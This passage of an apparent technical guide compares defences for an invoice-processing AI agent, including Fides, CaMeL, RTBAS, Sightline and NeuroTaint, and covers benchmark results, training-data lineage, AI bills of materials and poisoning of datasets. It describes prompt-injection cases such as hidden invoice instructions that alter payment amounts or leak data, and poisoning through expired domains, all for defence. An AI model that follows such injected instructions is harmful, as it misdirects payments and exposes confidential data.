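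If the policy requires only a trusted decision, the payment goes through. If it also requires a trusted amount, Fides blocks the payment until the amount is endorsed, for example by matching it to the purchase order. For outgoing data, a second policy checks that every recipient is allowed to read it. The same labels and policy always produce the same answer, whatever the hostile text contains.

In some tasks, the main model needs information from untrusted text, such as whether an email contains an invoice. Fides can restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer and record this restriction in the label. A policy can then accept the answer, because one bit is too little to carry an instruction. The main model can also read the variable's full contents, but this makes the context untrusted, and Fides will then block later calls that need a trusted decision.

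Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that no confidential value passes directly to where an outsider can observe it. The proof doesn't cover implicit flows. If the invoice agent emails suppliers to confirm their bank details only when an invoice differs from the register, a supplier who gets the email learns that the two differ. To prevent this, the company would have to forbid the agent from sending email after it has read the register, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

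### Fides on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attackers' tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Costa and colleagues used it to test defences with GPT-4o and published the results in May 2025. With no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. When the model first discarded the tools it didn't expect to need, 20 succeeded. Fides let 21 through with its policy checks off and none with them on. These counts exclude cases that the researchers thought the benchmark had scored wrongly, including three against Fides with its checks on.

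The result of zero depends on how the researchers chose the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but a company has no such list of attacks for its own system. The experiment shows that Fides works when the labels are right, but it doesn't measure how often a company will label its data correctly.

The checks also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

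| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | Fides with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables recovers much of the loss in three of the environments. It increases the loss in travel, where the policies already allow many tools in an untrusted context and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger model at the time, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some of the remaining failures are by design. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy should prevent if an outsider could have written the file.

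### Counting human approvals

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons are unfair to Fides. A company wouldn't let an ordinary agent make payments unsupervised, so a person would have to approve each one. The researchers therefore count how many approvals an agent needs. An agent with labels needs approval only when a call fails the policy check.

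They also built Prudentia, a successor to Fides that tells the model what the labels and policies are. The model has to justify opening a variable, and it can ask the user to endorse the contents. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. The results with GPT-5, the newest model they tested, were:

| Agent | Tasks completed without approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed in total |
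|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent; a person approves every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| Fides | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The total is an average over five runs and counts only the tasks that the agent completed. The benefit depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without approvals than Fides, 42.5% against 50.3%. The researchers roughly estimate that a banking task with GPT-4o costs 0.4 cents for an ordinary agent with label checks, 1.5 cents for Fides and 3.9 cents for Prudentia. The difference hardly matters for paying invoices, but it could for an agent that handles millions of short requests.

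These AgentDojo figures don't measure security, because the researchers counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that a person would reject any harmful call. That assumption is optimistic when the person is busy. Endorsing a whole email can also endorse text in it that shouldn't be trusted.

Kolluri and colleagues did test Prudentia against attacks, using WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. None diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. However, the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and an agent can do both without reading what other users wrote.

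### CaMeL plans first

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, and a quarantined model without tools extracts values from untrusted text when the program needs them. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a small Python function that allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

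For the invoice agent, the program might fetch the new emails, extract the order number and amount from each invoice, compare them with the purchase order and request payment. An instruction hidden in an invoice can't add a step that emails the supplier register to a stranger, because the program is written before the invoice is read. It can still change a value, such as the amount, so CaMeL needs policies as well as a fixed plan.

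In practice, CaMeL differs from Fides mainly in being less flexible. Kolluri and colleagues point out that a CaMeL plan can't depend on tool results, while Fides can open a variable and continue with fewer permissions. CaMeL suits a clerk who asks for the same routine every week. Fides is a better fit if the clerk asks the agent to deal with whatever is in the mailbox, although Fides will often have to stop and ask.

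Accounts of CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo agree more about its security than about how much it reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies CaMeL to teams of agents, describes the reduction as comparatively modest. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss in completed tasks at up to 30% for deterministic defences, which they say include CaMeL and Fides. A company should measure the loss on its own tasks, since the Fides results vary so much between environments.

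Nikolaou and colleagues' own system, CaMeLoT, adds a check before the program starts. It converts the plan into a diagram of possible states and has a model checker, a tool that examines every path through such a diagram, look for violations. One of its rules is

**AG**(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

**AG** means "in every state on every path", so the rule requires that whenever the plan sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount is tainted. If a path breaks a rule, the model checker returns that path, and the privileged model tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops. It also can't check conditions that depend on actual values, so CaMeL still has to check those at runtime.

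The rule above would reject every plan the invoice agent makes, because the amount always comes from an invoice. The company would have to write the comparison with the purchase order into the rule as an endorsement. This takes extra work, but it allows a mechanical check that no path in the plan skips the comparison, which a hand trace can't provide.

### RTBAS removes text before deciding

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary design, in which one model reads the conversation and chooses the next step. It adds a screener that decides which parts of the conversation matter for that step and masks the rest, so the next output needs only the labels of the parts that remain. If the resulting tool call breaks a policy, the user has to confirm it.

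Suppose the invoice agent reads an untrusted newsletter and then has to pay a bill that the clerk dictated in full. Fides would hide the newsletter when it arrives. RTBAS lets the newsletter into the conversation but masks it before the model requests the payment, so the request stays trusted.

Zhong and colleagues tried two screeners. One is a language model that reads the conversation and names the relevant parts. The other is a small neural network that uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the output. In tests on AgentDojo in February 2025, RTBAS stopped all attacks that violated the policies and reduced task completion under attack by less than 2%. In tests of accidental leaks of private data, RTBAS ran the right calls without confirmation in all but one task.

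Attention scores alone don't cleanly separate relevant from irrelevant text. On a scale from 0 to 1, between 74% and 86% of the scores for irrelevant text were below 0.2. But 14% of the scores for relevant text were also below 0.2 when GPT-4o ran the agent, and 44% were when Claude ran it.

A bad choice by the screener poses limited danger. If it masks something the agent needed, the agent may fail at the task, but the masked text can't influence the model. If the screener leaves hostile text in, the label stays too, and the policy check still applies. The screener's weakness is that it reads hostile text itself, which could affect what it removes.

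### Marking too much or too little

All these systems are designed to avoid over-marking, in which labels spread to data that untrusted text never affected. Over-marking can continue until the agent can hardly act without approval. The opposite error is under-marking, in which data that untrusted text did affect loses its label, and this causes no visible trouble until someone exploits it.

The permissive method, which Siddiqui and colleagues proposed in 2024, looks for a smaller set of inputs that gives a similar output. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the system then generates the output again from the smaller set and keeps only those inputs' labels. If the invoice agent's answer stays much the same without one untrusted email, the system can drop the email's text along with its label, as RTBAS does. Zhong and colleagues, whose own system competes with this one, say that even the optimised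 version needs 16 to 64 extra model calls when there are four to six levels of label, and that the method doesn't define how labels should pass to tool calls.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that hiding data in variables and running the model several times can each make an agent too slow for some uses.

Geometric Information Flow is faster because it doesn't need to rerun the model without each input. It uses gradients and a related quantity, Fisher information, to estimate how much small changes to an input would alter the model's output probabilities. If they would barely alter them, the input appears to have little influence.

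This goes wrong when the model is confident. A model gives each possible next word (strictly, each token) a score *z* and converts the scores into probabilities. If the chosen word has probability *p*, the effect of a small change in its score on log *p* is

∂ log *p* / ∂*z* = 1 − *p*.

At *p* = 0.6 this is 0.4, but at *p* = 0.999 it is only 0.001. Suppose a line in an invoice makes the model answer "approved" with 99.9% confidence. The line determined the answer, but its measured influence is close to zero because a small change to the line would barely change the model's confidence. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that for one in five outputs, Qwen3-8B left less than 1% of the probability to any other word. Xu, Li and colleagues built a competing tool, but the objection follows from the formula and doesn't depend on their experiments.

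Removing one input at a time and watching for a change works poorly when two inputs contain the same information. If the same bank account appears in both the email and the attached invoice, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so neither seems to have any influence. On duplicated content, this test scored between 54 and 69 on a scale where guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100.

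Sightline uses attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the usual design for language models) passes information from one position in the text to another. It gives a computer-checked proof that small changes to an input can affect the output only through attention to that input. In practice, the model attends to every input at least slightly. Sightline also proves that an input with very faint attention can still decide the output, so faint attention doesn't show that an input is harmless.

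So Sightline lets the user choose an acceptable share of missed flows, such as 1%, and uses labelled examples to find a cut-off that achieves it. In tests on code from 2,103 groups of related software projects, it missed about 1% of real flows and removed 44% to 66% of the false ones, depending on the model. It takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. When the researchers added it to an agent with label checks, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels and let no attack through.

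This is a good result, but the 1% is an average over calls that resemble the labelled examples, and an attacker who finds wording that Sightline misses can reuse it. Fides and CaMeL don't have this weakness, because their rules apply to every text with a given label, whatever its wording. Sightline also leaves the text in the context when it drops the label, so a mistake can give a trusted label to something an attacker wrote. Such a mistake would matter little for sorting newsletters, but a company shouldn't rely on Sightline alone for payments.

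### NeuroTaint looks for influence afterwards

NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent*, examines the agent's logs after a run. When the agent has used a sensitive tool, NeuroTaint looks for signs that untrusted data affected the call:

- It adds a unique code to each piece of incoming text and checks whether the code reappears.
- It looks for shared strings of characters.
- It compares meanings, using numerical representations of the text.
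- It compares meanings again after splitting long documents into short passages.
- If nothing matches, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call without the untrusted text.

The last test is for implicit flows, where harm comes from "influence, not content alone", as *From Agent Traces to Trust* puts it. For example, if an invoice leads the agent to postpone all other payments, the later calls may contain none of the invoice's wording.

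These tests differ a lot in strength. If the unique code turns up in an outgoing email, the text almost certainly came from the invoice. If the code is absent, the agent may still have paraphrased the invoice. The last test is only a language model's guess about a run that never happened, and its confidence score is the model's own estimate.

The researchers built a benchmark of 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Ten of the 13 misses involved text whose meaning had faded through repeated rewriting or storage in memory. Most false alarms occurred when the output was merely about the same subject as the untrusted text, or when the model already knew the information.

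On the same benchmark, Fides missed 92 flows and raised 106 false alarms. These counts are weak evidence of how well Fides protects an agent, because the test used it as a detector, while it is designed to block calls that break a policy. If the policy forbids untrusted data from reaching a payment, Fides is right to stop the call even when the data turns out to be harmless.

NeuroTaint runs after the agent has finished, so it can't stop a payment, but it can help an investigator find out which of 50 emails led to one. It adds about a quarter of a second per run. The main results used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint found only 55% of the intended flows, partly because the stronger model resisted some attacks before they reached a sensitive tool.

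### What a guarantee leaves out

Enforcing a policy does not guarantee that the agent is secure, because false data can still satisfy the policy. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The agent then sends the empty summary to the right person without breaking any rule. A stricter policy could require the summary to be trusted, but it would also block every accurate summary of an outsider's email.

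Wrong labels cause failures that the system can't detect. In one AgentDojo banking task, the user asks the agent to change the password if there is a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a large transaction amount suspicious and changed the password. Fides allowed this because amounts had the label "trusted". But anyone who can send the user money can choose the amount, so if the label also covers incoming payments, an outsider could trigger the change. Labels can also be wrong about who may read something. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, and acknowledge that people may have shared it more widely.

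A wrong policy has the same effect. The policies in the Fides experiments allowed an agent with untrusted text in its context to send Slack messages if the messages contained no web links and disclosed nothing confidential. AgentDojo counted some of these messages as successful attacks, while the researchers counted them as permitted. Both counts are defensible, but a company that doesn't want strangers to write messages in its name would need a stricter policy.

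The guarantee doesn't cover side channels either. An outsider might learn something from the order of tool calls, how long the agent takes, or how much data it sends. The proofs also assume that the user and the tools are trustworthy. If an attacker has tampered with a tool's description, which the model reads as part of its instructions, the labels will be wrong from the start.

### The evidence each method can supply

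A company can combine these methods. For the invoice agent, CodeQL could check the ordinary code, Fides or CaMeL could control payments and outgoing email, and NeuroTaint could help after an incident.

| Method | When it works | Evidence it can supply | What the evidence doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL and similar tools | Before release | Paths through the code, with locations | What happens inside a model call |
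| PRISM | Before release, from recorded outputs | How each input appeared in an output, and a judgement on whether it can reach a dangerous operation | What the model would do with different text |
| Fides and Prudentia | Before each tool call | The labels of the decision and its arguments, the policy, and the result of the check | That the labels and policies are right |
| CaMeL | Before the run and before each tool call | The plan, the origin and permitted readers of each value, and the reason for each decision | That the extracted values are true |
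| CaMeLoT | Before the run | A check of every path in the plan, or an example of a path that breaks a rule | Conditions that depend on actual values |
| RTBAS | Before each step | Which text the model could see, its labels, and any confirmation by the user | That the screener chose well, or that the user read the request |
| Permissive method | While generating an output | The smaller set of inputs that produced the output | That hostile text had no effect on which inputs the system kept |
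| Geometric Information Flow | For each model call | An estimate of each input's influence | That an input with a low score had no influence |
| Sightline | For each recorded model call | A list of likely influences, with an average rate of misses | That it has missed nothing in a particular attack |
| NeuroTaint | After the run | A likely path from a source to a sink, with the type of match | That no other influence existed |

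## Tracing training data and model components to their origins

Data lineage is a record of how data moves through development, from a dataset through cleaning, training, fine-tuning and merging to every deployed system that depends on it. Analysts use this record to trace tampering with training data, which a runtime trace can't show. A runtime trace starts with the data an agent reads while it works, and by then the effect of any earlier tampering is already in the model's weights.

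### One example in both directions

Suppose the company stops renting a model for the invoice agent and downloads one instead. It fine-tunes two versions of the model by training them further on smaller datasets, one to read invoices and the other to sort emails. It then merges the two versions by averaging their weights, so that the agent needs only one model. Two other systems use the fine-tuned versions separately.

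| Item | Direct inputs |
|---|---|
| **Datasets** | |
| Public collection | 200,000 sample invoices from the web |
| Invoice archive | The company's past invoices |
| Sorted emails | Emails that clerks labelled by hand |
| Cleaned set | Public collection, invoice archive |
| **Models** | |
| Base model | The supplier's undisclosed data |
| Reading model | Base model, cleaned set |
| Sorting model | Base model, sorted emails |
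| Merged model | Reading model, sorting model |
| **Deployed systems** | |
| Invoice agent | Merged model |
| Expense checker | Reading model |
| Mailbox filter | Sorting model |

A researcher then reports that the public collection contains poisoned invoices. The analyst looks for everything made from the collection, then everything made from those items, and so on. Taint spreads by the same rule as at runtime, so it passes to the cleaned set, the reading model and the merged model. The invoice agent and the expense checker are therefore exposed, but the mailbox filter is not.

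The search also works backwards. If the invoice agent starts approving a surcharge that it should query, the analyst traces the merged model back to its inputs, and then traces the inputs of each of those. Any dataset in the table could be the cause: the public collection, the invoice archive, the sorted emails or whatever the supplier used. The expense checker can help narrow the list. If it approves the surcharge too, the sorted emails are a less likely cause, because the expense checker doesn't depend on them.

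An input missing from the records can make both searches incomplete. Suppose a developer used the reading model to suggest labels for the emails, and the clerks corrected only the obvious mistakes. The sorting model then depends indirectly on the public collection, and the mailbox filter belongs on the list of exposed systems.

### Versions, hashes and logs

An entry such as "public collection" is too vague because it omits the version. If the poisoned invoices first appeared in the third version and the company trained on the second, none of its systems are exposed. The record needs to identify the exact version, usually by a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing one byte changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash under a current standard such as SHA-256.

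The US National Security Agency and five other agencies recommend signing the original data and having whoever changes it sign each revision (NSA, 2025). A lasting change to an item, such as cropping an image, should create a new database entry that documents the change. The database should be append-only where feasible, so that nobody can change earlier entries unnoticed. Developers should verify the database's certificate before a training run and abort the run if the check fails.

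For the cleaning step, a transformation log would record the hashes of the two input datasets, the version and settings of the cleaning script, the items the script removed, the person who ran it and the hash of the output. If the log shows that the script removed all the poisoned invoices as duplicates, they went no further. Without a log, the company has to assume that the poisoned invoices reached the reading model.

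To protect confidentiality, the NSA guidance also recommends that organisations generally classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input, which is close to Denning's rule for combining data. Similarly, a cautious developer would treat a model trained on confidential invoices as confidential, since a model can reproduce parts of its training data.

### What a hash or signature proves

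A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since someone recorded the hash. A valid signature also shows that the holder of a particular key signed it. Neither shows that the file was clean when it was hashed or signed. If the public collection already contained the poisoned invoices when its publisher signed it, every later check will succeed, as customers' checks of the compromised SolarWinds software did.

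Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, so a hash of the list stays the same when someone replaces the images. An attacker can replace them by buying expired domains that the list still points to. According to the NSA, about $1,000 is often enough to poison a dataset effectively, and as little as $60 can be enough for COYO-700M. The remedy is to publish a hash of each image and discard any download that doesn't match.

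A model consists of several files. OWASP's *Development-time threats* points out that changing the tokenizer (which splits text into units), the configuration or the code that runs the model can be as harmful as changing the weights, so a signature should cover all of them. The Open Source Security Foundation released a stable tool for signing whole models in April 2025.

### AI bills of materials

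An AI bill of materials records lineage in a standard format, so a company's customers can combine it with their own records more easily than they could a spreadsheet. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a program's components. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has recommended including models and their data in SBOMs since 2023, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026).

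In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of national cybersecurity agencies, published voluntary minimum contents for a bill of materials for AI systems. Each dataset's entry includes a hash, the origin, the collection and processing steps, and any dataset it largely derives from. Each model's entry includes a hash and the lineage, including any earlier model used for fine-tuning or distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. The bill of materials also describes how data flows between the system's components, and a taint trace could supply much of this description. The working group warns that a bill of materials isn't enough alone and has to feed into tools such as vulnerability scanners.

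In July, CISA and 17 other organisations followed with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), a baseline for all software, including AI. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* reports that the baseline raises the number of minimum fields from seven to 17, adding component hashes and digital signatures, but creates no legal duty.

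The two main formats are CycloneDX, from OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, shows how to list a model's ancestors and, where known, its descendants. The file for the merged model would list the reading and sorting models as ancestors, and their files would each list the base model. The guide recommends describing each dataset as a separate component with its own provenance, instead of just mentioning it in the model's entry.

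A file can follow the format and still be wrong. One example in the guide lists a model's benchmark score as 58.2, with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72. Another gives two different datasets the same name. These errors are harmless in a manual, but software that checks only the format would probably accept them in a real record.

An SPDX file can also be valid but nearly empty. SPDX's *AI*, the page that defines the AI profile in version 3.0.1, requires a conformant record to link each AI package to one declared licence and one concluded licence. The profile's own conformance rules don't mention training data, so a buyer who needs the lineage should ask for particular fields, not just for "an SPDX file".

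### TAIBOM

*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue et al., 2025) proposes a stricter design, the Trusted AI Bill of Materials, in which the developer signs every component and the links between them. Training datasets go into a signed data pack. The record of a training run links the data pack and the training code to the resulting weights. The record of the deployed system then links those weights to the configuration and the code that runs the model. If someone replaces the weights after training, their hash no longer matches the recorded one. If a software library turns out to have a flaw, the links show which models the developer trained with it.

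Safronov and colleagues compared TAIBOM with existing formats and with model cards, which are descriptions that developers publish with their models:

| Task | TAIBOM | Model cards | SPDX and CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare training data | Signed, versioned datasets with hashes | Description only | References to datasets, no formal signing or provenance tracking |
| Detect changes to a dataset | Hash checks | Not supported | No checks on datasets |
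| Detect changes to code, weights or configuration | Checks on the running system | Not supported | A static list of dependencies |
| Trace a software flaw | To affected models and systems | Not supported | To the affected package |

This is a feature comparison by TAIBOM's own designers, not an experiment. They call the second task "data poisoning detection", which is too generous, because a hash check finds only tampering that happens after signing. They also treat the two existing formats more harshly in the table than in the text, where they acknowledge that both can store hashes.

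The comparison is now partly out of date, and some of it already was in 2025. It describes datasets in SPDX as generic files or packages, although SPDX 3.0 had introduced a dataset profile in 2024. The OWASP CycloneDX timeline shows that CycloneDX has supported attestations, which are formal statements that something meets a requirement, since version 1.6 in April 2024. Version 1.7, released in October 2025, can record where each piece of information came from and who is responsible for it, according to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v1.7 Released*. Ecma International made version 1.7 a formal standard that December in *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025).

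SPDX has changed more slowly. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes a release candidate with updated AI and dataset profiles and 76 types of relationship between items, up from 59. SPDX's *News & Announcements* listed no final release by mid-October 2026. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 Coming Soon* announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. Version 2.0 should be able to hold whole threat models and record the evidence and responsible party for each claim.

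These changes reduce TAIBOM's advantage but don't remove it. CycloneDX and SPDX can now describe most of the same links, but a supplier may leave them out, while TAIBOM requires signatures all the way from the data to the deployed system.

Safronov and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in TAIBOM. The design assumes that dataset providers and signers are trustworthy, so "trusted" doesn't mean "secure". They leave for future work a way to revoke signatures if a dataset later turns out to be poisoned. For very large datasets, they suggest signing hashes of only a sample of the data, which saves time but can miss a small attack. If an attacker alters 50 blocks, a random sample of 1% of all blocks has about a 60% chance of including none of them.

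### What the AIRS scans measured

The AI Risk Scanning framework (AIRS) tests some of what a bill of materials only lists. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three pilots at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory that led to AIRS.

The first pilot, Smurf, produced a bill of materials with ten categories, from training data to ethical considerations. The team found that a complete form wasn't enough to understand the model's security. Many entries relied on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and filling in the form by hand took too much work to do at scale.

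In the second pilot, the team tried the form on OPAL, the laboratory's internal platform for language models, and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models. They concluded that each question should address a specific threat. For example, a question about dataset provenance would address data poisoning. They also recommended allowing the answer "Undisclosed by publisher" and asking developers and deployers different questions, since a deployer usually can't describe the training data.

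The third pilot replaced much of the form with automatic scans, which the team ran on a compressed version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. One scan checks the file format, because some model files can run hidden code when loaded. It blocked a test file in an unsafe format. Another scan compares hashes, and it rejected a file in which the team had changed one byte. The team tested each of these two scans on only one planted fault.

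The team also tested for contamination, which is the presence of particular text in the training data. A model tends to give higher probabilities to text it was trained on, so the test compares the probabilities for suspect and clean text. The measure below, AUC, is the chance that the test ranks a random contaminated item above a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Run | AUC | Contaminated items found when 5% of clean items raise a false alarm |
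|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.512 | 26.7% |
| Contaminated | 0.646 | 50.0% |

These results are weak because the sample had only 30 items, and chance could plausibly produce a difference of this size. The figures are also noisy. In the control run, the AUC was almost exactly that of guessing, yet the detection rate was 26.7%, when guessing should give about 5%. In a separate test on OLMo-7B-Instruct, a model whose training data is public, the probabilities for text inside and outside the training data overlapped substantially. Nathanson and colleagues recommend using such tests to decide what to examine further, not to accept or reject a model.

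They also compared AIRS with SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 and found that neither had fields for file-loading rules or contamination test results. They were probably wrong that CycloneDX had no place for a base model or performance metrics. The March 2026 guide documents both for version 1.7 and says that support for describing models began with version 1.5.

### From exposure to cause

A dependency record shows exposure, meaning that a dataset went into a model, but not whether the dataset changed what the model does. Forty poisoned invoices among 200,000 may have had no noticeable effect on the reading model, or the merge may have diluted the effect. The invoice agent may also be approving the surcharge because of a hidden instruction in this week's invoice, in which case none of the training datasets is responsible.

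The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspect dataset and see whether the behaviour disappears. Training is partly random, so a careful team would do several runs with the dataset and several without it. This may be practical for the reading model, because fine-tuning takes much less compute than training from scratch. But the accounts department can't retrain the base model, and testing each invoice in the public collection separately would take 200,000 runs.

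Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the result without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics. If *z* is a training document and *t* is the behaviour to explain, the influence of *z* on *t* is

−∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

*L* is the loss, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to a text. Its gradient, ∇*L*, shows how the loss changes with each of the model's weights, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The result estimates how the loss on *t* would change if *z* counted slightly more in training. If *t* is the wrongly approved surcharge, the documents with the most negative values are the most likely causes, because they raised its probability.

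*H* is hard to work with because it has a row and a column for every weight, which makes 49 quintillion entries for a model with 7 billion weights. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation that works for models with up to 52 billion weights. They still needed a gradient for every document they considered, so one of their shortcuts was to preselect documents that shared words with the text in question. This step could miss a poisoned document with different wording.

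Accuracy is also a problem. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found influence estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) needs only a handful of trained models to match methods that train thousands, but even a handful is too many if the model is expensive to train.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is much faster because its task is easier. Within seconds, it searches the trillions of words used to train the open OLMo models for passages that match the model's output word for word. A match shows that the text was in the training data, but the model might have written the same sentence without it. For the invoice agent, it would be sensible to use methods like these to rank the suspect training examples, and then retrain the reading model without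 the most likely ones.

### When the supplier does not disclose its data

All the attribution methods above need access to the training data, and most also need the model's weights. The company has the base model's weights but not its training data. If another public collection is found to contain poisoned documents, the company can't tell whether the base model was trained on it. And whenever one of the company's systems misbehaves, the cause may be in data that the company can't examine.

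A company that rents a model can record even less about it. It can't compute a hash because it never receives the files, and the supplier could change the model without changing its name. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group advises writing "unknown" when the person compiling the record has no access to the file. This is better than leaving a blank, which might only mean that nobody looked.

The NSA guidance tells buyers to seek assurances about a model's data and sources, and to consider requiring a formal certificate that the supplier knows of no compromised data in the model. This certificate is useful, but it covers only poisoning that someone has already discovered. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary doesn't have to identify individual documents or their hashes, so it can suggest that a model is exposed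 but can rarely rule out exposure. For a high-risk system, the company can ask for more in the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires.

The company should treat the base model as untrusted until it has better information. The payment service's check against the register and the comparison with the purchase order protect against poisoned training data just as they do against a hostile invoice.

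## What the dossier should contain

The invoice agent's dossier is for a reviewer who took no part in the team's decisions and may read it years later. The company already has some of what the reviewer needs, including the data-flow diagram, the threat record T-07, the trace record F-02 and the table of models and datasets. Most of the remaining items connect those records to tests and to the people responsible.

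### The twelve items

| Item | Purpose | Question it answers | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope statement | Fix what the other items cover | Which system, version and use did the team examine? | Product manager |
| Versioned diagram | Let a reader find every component and data flow | How do the parts connect, and where does trust change? | Lead engineer |
| Asset and actor list | Set out what needs protection, and from whom | What is worth attacking, and who could reach it? | Security lead |
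| Threat register | Keep all threat records in one place | What can go wrong, and what did the team do about it? | Security lead |
| Source and sink inventory | Fix what the trace has to cover | Where does data enter, and where can it do harm? | Lead engineer |
| Trace results with endorsements | Record a decision for every risky path | Which data reaches a sink, and who allowed it? | Lead engineer |
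| Bill of materials | Identify every dataset, model and library | Does a newly reported flaw affect this system? | Lead engineer |
| Control list | Describe each safeguard once, however many threats it addresses | What protects the system, and who maintains it? | Security lead |
| Test evidence | Let another person repeat each check | Do the controls work in this version? | Test lead |
| Residual-risk acceptances | Make a named person responsible for what remains | What can still go wrong, and who agreed to that? | Head of accounts |
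| Instructions for deployers | Hand over the duties that the provider can't perform | What must the organisation using the system do? | Product manager |
| Change log | Connect each version to the records it affects | What has changed since the team wrote each record? | Lead engineer |

The owner keeps the item correct but doesn't have to write it. In a small company, one person may own most of the list, but even there, the engineer who built a control shouldn't also decide whether to accept the remaining risk. For the invoice agent, the head of accounts makes that decision, because their department would lose the money.

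The next table lists the minimum fields and their legal status. "Partly" means the act requires some of the content, usually under another name, and "no" means the field is good practice but not required. The AI Act column applies to high-risk systems and follows the European Commission's *Annex IV*. The Cyber Resilience Act column follows that act's rules on risk assessment and its Annex VII, which is reproduced in Springlex's *Annex VII Content of the technical documentation* (2024) and Prighter's *Annex VII*.

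| Item | Minimum fields | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope statement | Intended purpose, provider, version, excluded parts, assumptions about them | Yes | Yes |
| Versioned diagram | Components, data flows, trust boundaries, version, date | Partly: a description of the architecture | Partly: the same |
| Asset and actor list | Asset, its value, who can reach it, with what permissions | No | Partly: assets |
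| Threat register | The fields of T-07 | Partly: risk management | Yes, as a risk assessment |
| Source and sink inventory | Code, location, who can write to the source, possible harm at the sink | No | No |
| Trace results with endorsements | The fields of F-02, plus the full table of pairs | No | No |
| Bill of materials | Component, version, hash, supplier, direct inputs | Partly: software versions, outside components, training data | Yes, for software |
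| Control list | Identifier, what the control does, where it runs, threats addressed, owner | Yes | Yes |
| Test evidence | Control tested, system version, date, result, signature | Yes | Yes |
| Residual-risk acceptances | Remaining risk, reason for accepting it, name, date, review date | Partly: the judgement, but not a named person | No |
| Instructions for deployers | Known risks, required settings, warning signs, contact | Yes | Yes |
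| Change log | Version, date, reason, changed parts, affected records | Yes | Partly: software versions that affect compliance |

A provider that wants to do only what the law requires could leave out the two taint-tracing items, but it would then need another way to explain why its controls are in the right places.

The legal file needs more than these twelve items. Annex IV also requires an assessment of human oversight, a justification of the performance metrics, a plan for monitoring the system after release and a copy of the declaration of conformity. The Cyber Resilience Act adds a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities, a contact address for reporting them and a description of how the manufacturer distributes updates securely. As long as the company uses the invoice agent only in-house, it can treat all twelve items as voluntary, and the instructions for deployers become a page of advice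 for the clerk.

### The Spanish supervisor's list

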